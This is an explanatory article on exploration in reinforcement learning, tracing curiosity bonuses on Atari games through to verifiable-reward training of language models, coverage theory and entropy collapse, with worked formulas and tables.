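# Exploration without curiosity bonuses in the reinforcement learning of pretrained language models

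## What is exploration, and why did earlier agents need a curiosity bonus?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the screen of a video game), takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. Training adjusts the policy so that later rollouts collect more reward on average.

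That procedure gives the agent no information about where the reward is. Exploration means trying behaviour of unknown value to find better behaviour, and each such attempt takes the place of an attempt at the best behaviour found so far. When rewards are frequent, the agent gives up little by exploring, because ordinary random variation finds plenty of them. Exploration is harder when rewards are sparse. If only a long and fairly exact sequence of actions earns a reward, and the agent never finds it, every rollout scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

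Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game for the Atari 2600, became the standard example of a game that is hard to explore. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and its rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent pressing buttons at random reaches the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves that room once every few million. They add that good learning algorithms reliably reach about 2,500 points with no special method of exploring, but most of the level lies beyond that.

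### Random noise and novelty bonuses

The simplest way to explore is to add noise. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action it currently rates best, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random one. This is easy to implement and works well on many games. But the random actions aren't directed toward anything new, and they don't take into account where the agent has already been, even if it has reached the same dead end a thousand times. Suppose a reward requires ten correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. A player moving at random succeeds about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), or about once in a trillion if the sequence has twenty moves.

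A curiosity bonus is an added reward for novelty, surprise or uncertainty. The agent trains on

reward = game reward + β × bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Since the bonus arrives whether or not the game pays anything, training has a signal to work with even while the score stands at zero.

The oldest kind of bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, then

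bonus(s) = 1 / √N(s)

so that a first visit pays 1, a fourth visit pays a half and a hundredth pays a tenth. The square root is there for a reason. Uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the error of any average over N samples does, and the bonus therefore tracks how much the agent still has to learn there. Theorists had proved performance guarantees for this form in small environments. They had also proved that a bonus which shrinks as fast as 1/N can carry no such guarantee, because it fades before the agent has explored enough.

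Counting breaks down in large environments, where almost no state ever repeats exactly and every screen therefore looks equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability on the basis of the screens so far, and measured how far that probability rises after one more sight of the same screen. With ρ for the probability before and ρ′ for the probability after,

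N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen appeared once in the last 100, then ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula returns exactly 1. Unlike plain counting, a density model generalises, so a screen that only resembles earlier ones gets a pseudo-count above zero. With this bonus, their agent learned within 50 million frames to move consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms, when most published agents averaged a score close to zero. The same paper relates the pseudo-count to information gain, a measure of how much an observation changes a model's beliefs, and on that basis calls counting and curiosity "two sides of the same coin".

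Another family of bonuses rewards surprise. The agent has a model that predicts what will follow from its action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. This works badly when the environment is random. Television static, for example, stays unpredictable however long one watches, so an agent can collect the bonus forever by standing in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and it occurs in practice. In one of Burda and colleagues' experiments, an agent with this type of bonus ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because the game's controls were partly random and the agent could never be sure which side of the doorway it would land on.

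Their own method, random network distillation (RND), changes what there is to predict. They set up a neural network f with random weights and never train it. They then train a second network, f̂, to reproduce the output of f on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those in their training data, so the error is low on familiar screens and high on new ones. Because f is fixed and deterministic, the agent can't keep getting a bonus by watching static. The outputs of f are meaningless, but they only need to serve as prediction targets.

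With the game's own score removed from training altogether, an agent that maximised the RND bonus still found more than half of the rooms. With both rewards together, Burda and colleagues report these final average scores on six games with sparse rewards, against PPO (a standard algorithm for training policies) without a bonus:

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
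| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The gain is very large on three games and slight or absent on the others. The bonus also led to odd behavior. Once the agent had all the points it could reliably get, it would often jump back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous moments are rare in its past experience and so still earn a bonus. The agent did not plan far ahead. To finish the first level, it had to save two keys for the last two doors and leave nearer doors shut, but it happened on that strategy only occasionally.

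### What the Atari benchmarks found

By 2019 there were many such bonuses, and most papers tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, but with different learning algorithms and very different amounts of play. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) varied only the bonus. They attached two versions of pseudo-counts, RND, and a prediction-error bonus to the same strong learner, Rainbow, gave each agent 200 million frames, and compared them with Rainbow under plain ε-greedy exploration.

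Curiosity bonuses helped a great deal on Montezuma's Revenge, as their inventors claimed, but not on hard-exploration games in general. On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and RND averaged close to 5,000 points while ε-greedy did badly, though the newer RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts. On the six other games known for hard exploration, the bonuses did not visibly outperform ε-greedy, which clearly beat them on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, most of the benefit came from Montezuma's Revenge. Bonuses raised the score on a few other games and lowered it by about as much elsewhere. Neither tuning the settings on easier games nor a fivefold increase in play on the hard ones changed this.

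Ali Taïga and colleagues tested RND's bonus on its own. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), they acknowledge leaving out techniques that the original RND paper had shown to be critical to its score. That may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the baseline changed too. These games got their reputation for difficulty when an older, weaker learner made no progress on them with ε-greedy. A better learner with the same random noise matched the bonuses, although on most of these games all the agents stayed well below human scores. How much an agent needs a curiosity bonus therefore depends a good deal on what it can do without one.

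*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests the same bonuses on several kinds of network trained from scratch in small environments. In one environment, the agent must find an invisible path by probing, and a bonus raised the success rate of one architecture, RetNet, from 0.16 to 0.56. In another, the agent sees a list of symbols on a fixed schedule and has to repeat it backwards. That task requires no exploration, and no bonus changed the success rate by more than 0.08. When the agent was already rewarded for progress along the hidden path, RetNet reached 0.75 without a bonus and 0.61 with one of the two bonuses tested. These are toy environments, but it makes sense that a bonus helps when the agent has to seek out information that the reward does not already lead it to.

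### The same terms applied to language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict each token from those before it. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's distribution over outputs at the end of it is called the pretrained prior.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies to language models almost unchanged. The model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is one full response. The environment only appends the token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks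 the final answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running tests on a piece of code, and gives a reward if the answer is correct. The reward at earlier steps is usually zero.

That reward is very sparse by Atari standards. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce one particular three-token answer about once in two quadrillion attempts. Pretraining makes good responses more likely. Coverage is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to good responses, and for many problems it is high enough that a handful of samples will include a correct one.

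Most RLVR methods then learn by comparing samples with one another. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same problem, and each rollout i gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

advantage(i) = (reward(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in this form, with rewards of 0 and 1, and traces it to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero,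 so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) The model therefore learns nothing about a problem from a group with no successes, which is the same difficulty that earlier agents had with Montezuma's Revenge.

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. At a given point in the text it is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary and π(v) standing for the probability of v. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), a 90–10 split gives 0.33, and certainty gives zero. Averaging over positions gives the policy entropy of the model. Some training methods add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping this number up. That is a different thing from a curiosity bonus, because it pays for randomness as such and takes no account of whether an output is new. Without some such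 measure entropy often drops quickly towards zero during training, an effect known as entropy collapse.

Pass@k, finally, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, evaluators draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The choice of k can reverse a ranking. Imagine a test of two problems. Model A solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second, while model B solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.05. At k = 1, A scores 45% and B 17.5%. At k = 100, A is stuck at 50% and B is above 99%. Model A is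 the more reliable of the two, and B has the wider capability boundary, meaning the set of problems that a model solves at least once within some large, stated number of attempts.

Designers have repeatedly given agents curiosity bonuses, based on visit counts, prediction errors or random networks, and animals seem to have evolved something similar first. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes monkeys that give up some juice to see a cue that tells them what reward is coming, even though the cue does not change the reward. Some writers see this recurrence as a sign that curiosity is useful to almost any agent. They call gathering information a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning that it serves many different final goals, because an agent can usually expect to choose better if it learns something first. Decision theorists call this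 expected improvement the value of information. Language models are hard to fit into this view. Researchers have tried adding curiosity bonuses to them, but the methods that dominate current training explore mainly through random sampling of tokens, and agents that relied on similar noise made little progress in Montezuma's Revenge. Either these models are capable agents that can do without curiosity, or people did the exploring earlier, when they wrote the text the models trained on.

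## How does training explore when only correct answers are rewarded?

In RLVR the model explores by writing several answers to the same question, and a program checks which of them are right. One training step has five parts:

1. The trainer takes a problem with a checkable answer and gives it to the model as a prompt.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, say 16. They all start from the same prompt and differ only because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities.
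3. A program reads the final answer of each attempt and pays 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The trainer computes the advantage of each attempt, which is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations.
5. The update moves the model's weights in the direction

advantage × Σ ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt.

Training checks only the final answer, so all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods assign credit from the full result, although classical reinforcement learning has alternatives.

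Successes have the largest effect when they are rare. If one attempt in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. If eight are correct, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If 15 are correct, each success gets only +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. So a lucky success on a hard problem strongly shifts the model towards the approach it used in that attempt.

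None of the five parts depends on whether an attempt is new. A correct solution earns the same reward of 1 whether the model has written it a thousand times or never before. The trainer can adjust the randomness of sampling through the temperature, T, which replaces each token probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). A 90–10 split between two tokens becomes about 99–1 at T = 0.5 and 75–25 at T = 2. This changes how varied the samples are, but it doesn't direct them toward any particular kind of solution.

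A little randomness per token adds up over a long answer. Suppose the model's most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of sampling the most likely token every time is below 1%, so 16 attempts will almost certainly produce 16 different texts. Many of them may differ only in wording, though. How much the approaches to the problem vary depends on the probability the model already assigns to each approach.

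### Groups that teach nothing

A group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, as the earlier example of eight wrong answers showed. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. How often this occurs depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. For groups of 16:

| Success rate per attempt | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed | Mixed group, so the model learns |
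|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | about 0 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85.1% | about 0 | 14.9% |
| 5% | 44.0% | about 0 | 56.0% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.002% | over 99.99% |
| 95% | about 0 | 44.0% | 56.0% |

Larger groups make a correct answer more likely but require more compute. For a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. No practical group size would be enough for a model without pretraining, because a policy that chooses uniformly among 50,000 tokens produces a given ten-token answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷.

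The model may still learn to solve a problem with a low success rate, because it uses the same weights for all problems. Training on problems that it solves half the time may raise its chance on a harder one from 0.1% to 5%, and then the groups of answers sampled for the harder problem start to include both correct and incorrect answers. When that doesn't happen, a trainer can drop the problem, sample more answers to it, or use outside help, such as a stronger model's solution.

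### What coverage does for learning

The arithmetic above assumes a given success rate and plain sampling, but a better algorithm might need fewer samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much a better algorithm can achieve and how much must come from the pretrained model.

The analysis separately counts reward queries, which are the responses the algorithm gets graded, and the samples it draws, which stand in for computing time. The algorithm can access the model only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns a response. A weak oracle samples only from the pretrained model, π₀, while a strong one samples from any model in the family that training could produce.

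The goal is a policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from π₀:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of that distance. In their setting the best policy has a simple form. It multiplies the pretrained probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which this best policy, π*, raises the probability of any response:

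C = max π*(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt)

A small C means good coverage. Suppose a prompt has one correct response with a pretrained probability of 1 in 1,000, the reward is 1 and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the correct response a probability of about 96%, so C is about 957, close to the 1,000 samples the pretrained model would need on average to find it. If the pretrained probability were 1 in a billion, the best policy would raise it only to about 0.002%, because the penalty for moving further would exceed the extra reward. The same penalty keeps C from exceeding exp(maximum reward/β), which is about 22,000 here.

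Their theorem concerns any algorithm that learns through such an oracle, even a strong one. With rewards of size 1 and a large enough number of features (the quantities that describe a response), the algorithm needs at least on the order of

min{ C, exp(1/(2β)) }

samples, unless it has an eighth or more of all possible responses graded. To prove this, Foster and colleagues hide a single good response that the pretrained model rarely produces. The algorithm can search blindly through parameter settings until one happens to favour the hidden response, which takes exponentially long in the number of features. Or it can draw about C samples from the pretrained model until the response turns up.

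A method can need few grades even when coverage is poor. Passive methods, which sample from the current model and grade every sample, need a number of grades that grows with C. But an earlier method called XPO adds an exploration bonus to the training objective, and the number of grades it needs doesn't depend on coverage. However, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Foster and colleagues prove that no training objective can keep both grades and computing time low if the method explores only with policies from the family it is training. Such a bonus can therefore reduce grading but, in the worst case, not computation. In RLVR, reducing grading helps only modestly when the check compares two numbers, and more when it runs a long test suite or a formal proof checker.

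SpannerSampling, the algorithm they propose, gets around this by spending more computation on sampling. It represents each response by its features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. It works in two phases:

- In the spanner phase, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the pretrained model. It has a pair graded only if the two responses differ in a way that the pairs already graded don't cover. There are only so many independent ways to differ, so the number of grades stays bounded however many samples the algorithm draws.
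- In the exploration phase, it estimates the weights from all the grades so far. It then draws more responses from the pretrained model and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its predicted reward, a procedure called rejection sampling. The kept responses go to the grader, and the cycle repeats. Where the graded pairs provide too little information for a reliable prediction, the algorithm sets the predicted difference in reward to zero.

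The number of grades then doesn't depend on C, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C, as the theorem requires. The spanner phase searches for novel responses, but novelty only determines which responses to grade and is never part of the reward.

So far a response has counted as a single choice. Foster and colleagues also define coverage token by token, as the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any next token, given the tokens before it. If the best policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 50 positions, the token-level coefficient is 2, while the coefficient for the whole response is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The running time of their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling depends on the token-level coefficient. The algorithm can return to a partial response and try continuations from there. It learns the policy from the last position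 to the first, using a small set of informative partial responses for each position. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof. Ordinary RLVR writes each attempt from the beginning, so it gets no reward until a single attempt gets all the unlikely steps right.

The multi-turn result also assumes that the best policy can be written token by token in the same form as the pretrained model, and it is described as a proof of concept because the other factors in the running time are large. The algorithms apply only to a simplified model, equivalent to a language model with every layer frozen except the last. The lower bound is a worst case built on a single prompt, so it leaves out the help that a real model gets from easier problems. For these reasons, C does not predict how long a particular training run will take. The theorem does establish that no general method of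 exploring can replace a pretrained model that already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

### Games where human play did the exploring

Two game-playing systems relied on such a prior before RLVR existed. AlphaStar, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies in real time. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. AlphaStar's developers believed that, without prior knowledge, even a strong system for training agents against one another had almost no chance of finding a successful strategy.

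In StarCraft II, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first builds air units because it uses them clumsily, so small random deviations keep leading it back to what it knows. To discover that air units are worthwhile, it would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps by luck. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore began by training a policy to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. This policy alone ranked above 84% of human players. Starting from this policy, reinforcement learning raised the agent above 99.8%.

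The human data continued to guide the agent during reinforcement learning. A KL loss penalised the agent for moving away from the imitation policy. The main agents also sometimes received extra rewards for following a build order or a mix of units taken from a human game. These rewards were close to the reverse of a curiosity bonus, because they rewarded the agent for doing what people had already done. They still helped exploration by preserving a wide range of human strategies that the agent would otherwise have abandoned.

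OpenAI's Minecraft agent needed a prior learned from video. Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, and the agent played with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, at 20 actions per second. Chopping one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the player is already facing the tree. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) put the chance that a naive random policy does this at (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

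Minecraft videos are plentiful online, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers actions from video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model sees the frames after an action as well as those before it. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. On its own, this policy made a crafting table about once every five hours, while the contractors made more than five an hour.

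For reinforcement learning they set the agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way. Contractors usually needed more than 20 minutes. The starting point determined how far each agent got over about 1.3 million episodes:

- An agent with random initial weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
- An agent that started from the imitation policy learned every step up to mining iron ore and building a furnace. It didn't learn to smelt iron.
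- An agent whose policy had had further training on videos of the early game made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

Smelting is a clear case of missing coverage. Baker and colleagues think the agent failed to smelt iron because the imitation policy was too unlikely to try it, even with all the materials at hand. The random agent also failed, although its reward wasn't especially sparse. It would have been rewarded for the very first log, but it didn't get even that far.

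Without a KL loss towards the pretrained policy, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. While the agent was learning to chop wood, it probably lost later skills, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn any reward. Pretrained skills therefore help exploration only if training preserves them until they can be rewarded.

### What training added to Llama 2

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on mathematics word problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They compared several methods, including PPO, which updates the model from its own recent attempts, and expert iteration. Expert iteration samples 96 solutions per question, removes the wrong ones and the duplicates, trains the original model on the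 rest, and repeats.

Expert iteration worked best for models that had already had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. It raised the 7B model's accuracy from 41% to 48% when the model always chose its most likely token, and its pass@96 from 72% to 80%. But half as much supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, already gave a pass@96 of 76%. The extra supervised training had made the model more accurate but its answers less varied. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough tries.

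Three other observations supported the researchers' view that the models were drawing on what they knew from pretraining and hardly explored beyond it. Training converged after only about 60,000 attempts, or fewer. The methods performed similarly, although PPO often learns far faster than expert iteration when a network starts from scratch. Rewards for correct intermediate steps, which should help an agent that has trouble exploring, didn't improve the results. The researchers describe the pretrained model as a strong prior that makes exploration possible in such a large space but also appears to limit it.

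The paper states that most models of a similar size are within 3% of the best on pass@96, but some of its results don't support this. The fine-tuned 7B models range from 71% to 81%, and only three of the eight are within three points of the best. The runs without supervised fine-tuning fit the claim even less well. With two worked examples in its prompt, the 13B model solved 27% of the problems at least once, and after reinforcement learning it solved 83%. The same model reaches about the same level (84%) after training on worked solutions, so the ability may already have been latent in the pretrained model. A pass@96 score can't settle this, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails all 96 attempts 38% of the time, and that result looks the same as a problem it could never solve.

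Havrilla and colleagues could also add only a little randomness. When they started PPO from the pretrained model, they had to lower the temperature to 0.2 during training because higher settings often led to collapse. An Atari agent can press random buttons and still be playing the game, but a language model that samples too freely stops producing sensible text.

### The price of staying close to the prior

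The Llama 2 experiments used PPO with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, and without it the model collapsed after a little more than a hundred updates. The Minecraft agent needed a similar term. But a penalty that protects old skills also discourages new behaviour. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, isolated this effect in a small experiment. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out the steps. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers.

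Success depended on a handful of tokens. At the point where the calculation reached the extra digit, the model was tempted to continue as if the number were shorter, and if it got that token wrong, the whole answer was wrong. The pretrained model was also much less certain about these tokens than about the rest. So Vassoyan and colleagues weighted the penalty by the pretrained model's certainty at each token:

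certainty = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the next token and H_max is its largest possible value. The penalty is at full strength where the pretrained model is sure and nearly vanishes where it is guessing. In the test with eight-digit numbers, this version clearly outperformed the ordinary penalty. Under the ordinary one, the probability of the right choice at the critical tokens kept falling back to its initial level.

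This is a toy task on a small model, and the method would not help where the pretrained model is confidently wrong. A broader prior also did not guarantee better exploration. Models pretrained on longer numbers started ahead but tended to plateau during reinforcement learning, perhaps because they made fewer early mistakes to learn from.

### What published recipes add to sampling

The recipes above differ in how they sample and in what else they use to steer exploration:

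| Recipe | Starting point | How attempts vary | Other terms that affect exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues, StarCraft II | Imitation of human games | Sampling from the policy | KL loss towards the imitation policy; rewards for following human strategies; entropy bonus |
| Baker and colleagues, Minecraft | Imitation of human videos | Sampling from the policy | KL loss towards the pretrained policy; rewards for intermediate items |
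| Havrilla and colleagues, PPO | Llama 2 | 4 attempts per question, temperature 0.7 (0.2 without supervised fine-tuning) | KL penalty with weight 0.05 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, expert iteration | Llama 2 | 96 attempts per question, temperature 1.0 | Removal of duplicate solutions |
| Vassoyan and colleagues | GPT-2 trained on shorter sums | Sampling from the policy | KL penalty weighted by certainty |

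None of these recipes rewards the agent for novelty. Expert iteration comes closest by removing duplicates, which stops a solution from counting many times but gives no extra reward for an unusual one. Most of the added terms keep the agent near its prior.

Current RLVR belongs to the same family. Yang and colleagues credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular, and report that PPO and GRPO, which uses the group advantage described above, dominate today's training pipelines. The survey also covers other options, namely entropy bonuses, curiosity bonuses, tree search and ordering problems by difficulty. Some developers also loosen the limits on each update to keep the samples varied.

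Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the full training recipes for their leading closed models. Those recipes may include undisclosed exploration terms, so the absence of curiosity bonuses from open recipes doesn't show that frontier models train without them.

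## Why does the model's output narrow during training, and does that do harm?

RLVR explores only by sampling, so it depends on the model's attempts staying varied. But each update makes the attempts that just succeeded more likely, so later attempts grow more alike, and policy entropy usually falls fast.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how fast entropy falls during training. They trained 11 base models (models fresh from pretraining) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems for 2,400 steps. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added very little.

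Entropy and accuracy moved together so closely that a single curve fitted both. If R is accuracy on test problems and H is policy entropy, then

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.6. An entropy of 0.5 then goes with an accuracy of 27%, an entropy of 0.1 with 38%, and an entropy of zero with 40%. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the curve has a ceiling at b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted it to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used it to forecast the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Switching to another learning algorithm left the curve where it was, and both constants changed smoothly with the size of the model.

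The law's good fit doesn't establish its literal meaning, that a model gains accuracy by losing randomness and stops improving when the randomness runs out. Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off will lie near some simple curve, whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues also fitted the law only to runs in which nothing interfered with entropy. They doubt that it is universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other starting models or with solutions from outside the model. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still rises, which requires knowing what pushes entropy down.

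### How an update changes entropy

The model gives every possible token v a score z(v), the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

with the sum running over all tokens u. A training step changes the logits by small amounts Δz(v). The effect on entropy follows in three steps:

1. Entropy is H = −Σ π(v) log π(v). To first order its change is −Σ Δπ(v) log π(v), because the remaining term is the sum of all the changes in probability, which is zero.
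2. Each probability changes by Δπ(v) = π(v) × (Δz(v) − m), where m is the average of Δz weighted by the probabilities. A token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average.
3. Putting the second line into the first gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely, and then entropy falls.

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.80. Raising a single logit by 0.1 has these effects:

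| Token whose logit rises by 0.1 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| Probability 0.7 | −0.031 |
| Probability 0.2 | +0.016 |
| Probability 0.1 | +0.015 |

Raising a token's probability narrows the distribution when the token starts above exp(−H), where H is the distribution's entropy, and widens it when the token starts below that level, which is 0.45 here.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning the logits change by

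Δz(v) = η × π(v) × A(v)

where η is the step size and A(v) is the average advantage of attempts that choose token v. Suppose the likeliest of the three tokens leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the other two 40% of the time. Entropy then falls by about 0.020η per step. If the least likely token is the one with the 60% success rate, entropy rises, but only by about 0.006η, because the factor π(v) makes rare tokens move slowly. Even when a rare choice is better by the same margin, training widens the distribution at less than a third of the speed.

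In practice, more likely tokens are usually better, because the model learned a good deal in pretraining. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was highest on easy problems. Part of the early fall in entropy therefore reflects how good the pretrained model's guesses already were.

The derivation treats every logit as if it could move independently, although in a real model they all depend on the same weights. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared predicted and measured changes in entropy between successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The formula still predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in its size.

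Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested how successes and failures affect entropy. When an attempt scores above its group's average, the update makes the tokens it used more likely and all others less likely. Attempts mostly contain tokens that were already likely, so these updates tend to narrow the model's output. Updates from below-average attempts tend to widen it, because they make the model's usual tokens less likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on one type of attempt at a time. Entropy started at about 0.37. It fell to 0.015 with above-average attempts alone and rose to 0.88 with below-average attempts alone.

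### Why a plain entropy bonus did badly

The obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy H, multiplied by a fixed weight α, to the training objective. Cui and colleagues tried four weights. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy rose uncontrollably. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of a series of training runs, found no stable setting for a uniform bonus.

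Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, offer an explanation. They had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B answer problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest, and measured the entropy at more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.67 at only a fifth. The near-certain tokens mostly finish a word, a formula or a piece of code. The uncertain ones, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, tend to be words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning can go in different directions.

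A uniform bonus raises entropy at near-certain tokens as well as forking tokens. If an answer contains 1,000 near-certain tokens and the bonus gives each one a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them come out right is about 0.004%. Wang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature at forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at the others could produce nonsense.

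The fixed weight is part of the problem. Jin and colleagues also ran an adaptive version, which applies the bonus only while entropy is below a target. It raises the weight in small steps when entropy is below the target and lowers it otherwise. This version kept entropy close to its starting level without harming accuracy.

None of this is evidence against curiosity bonuses, because an entropy bonus does not depend on novelty. A model that splits evenly between "thus" and "therefore" receives the same 0.69 nats at that point the first time and the millionth time. A count-based curiosity bonus would have shrunk to a thousandth of its first value by then. Conversely, an agent that follows a fixed plan into unfamiliar states receives a curiosity bonus but no entropy bonus.

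### Training only on the forks

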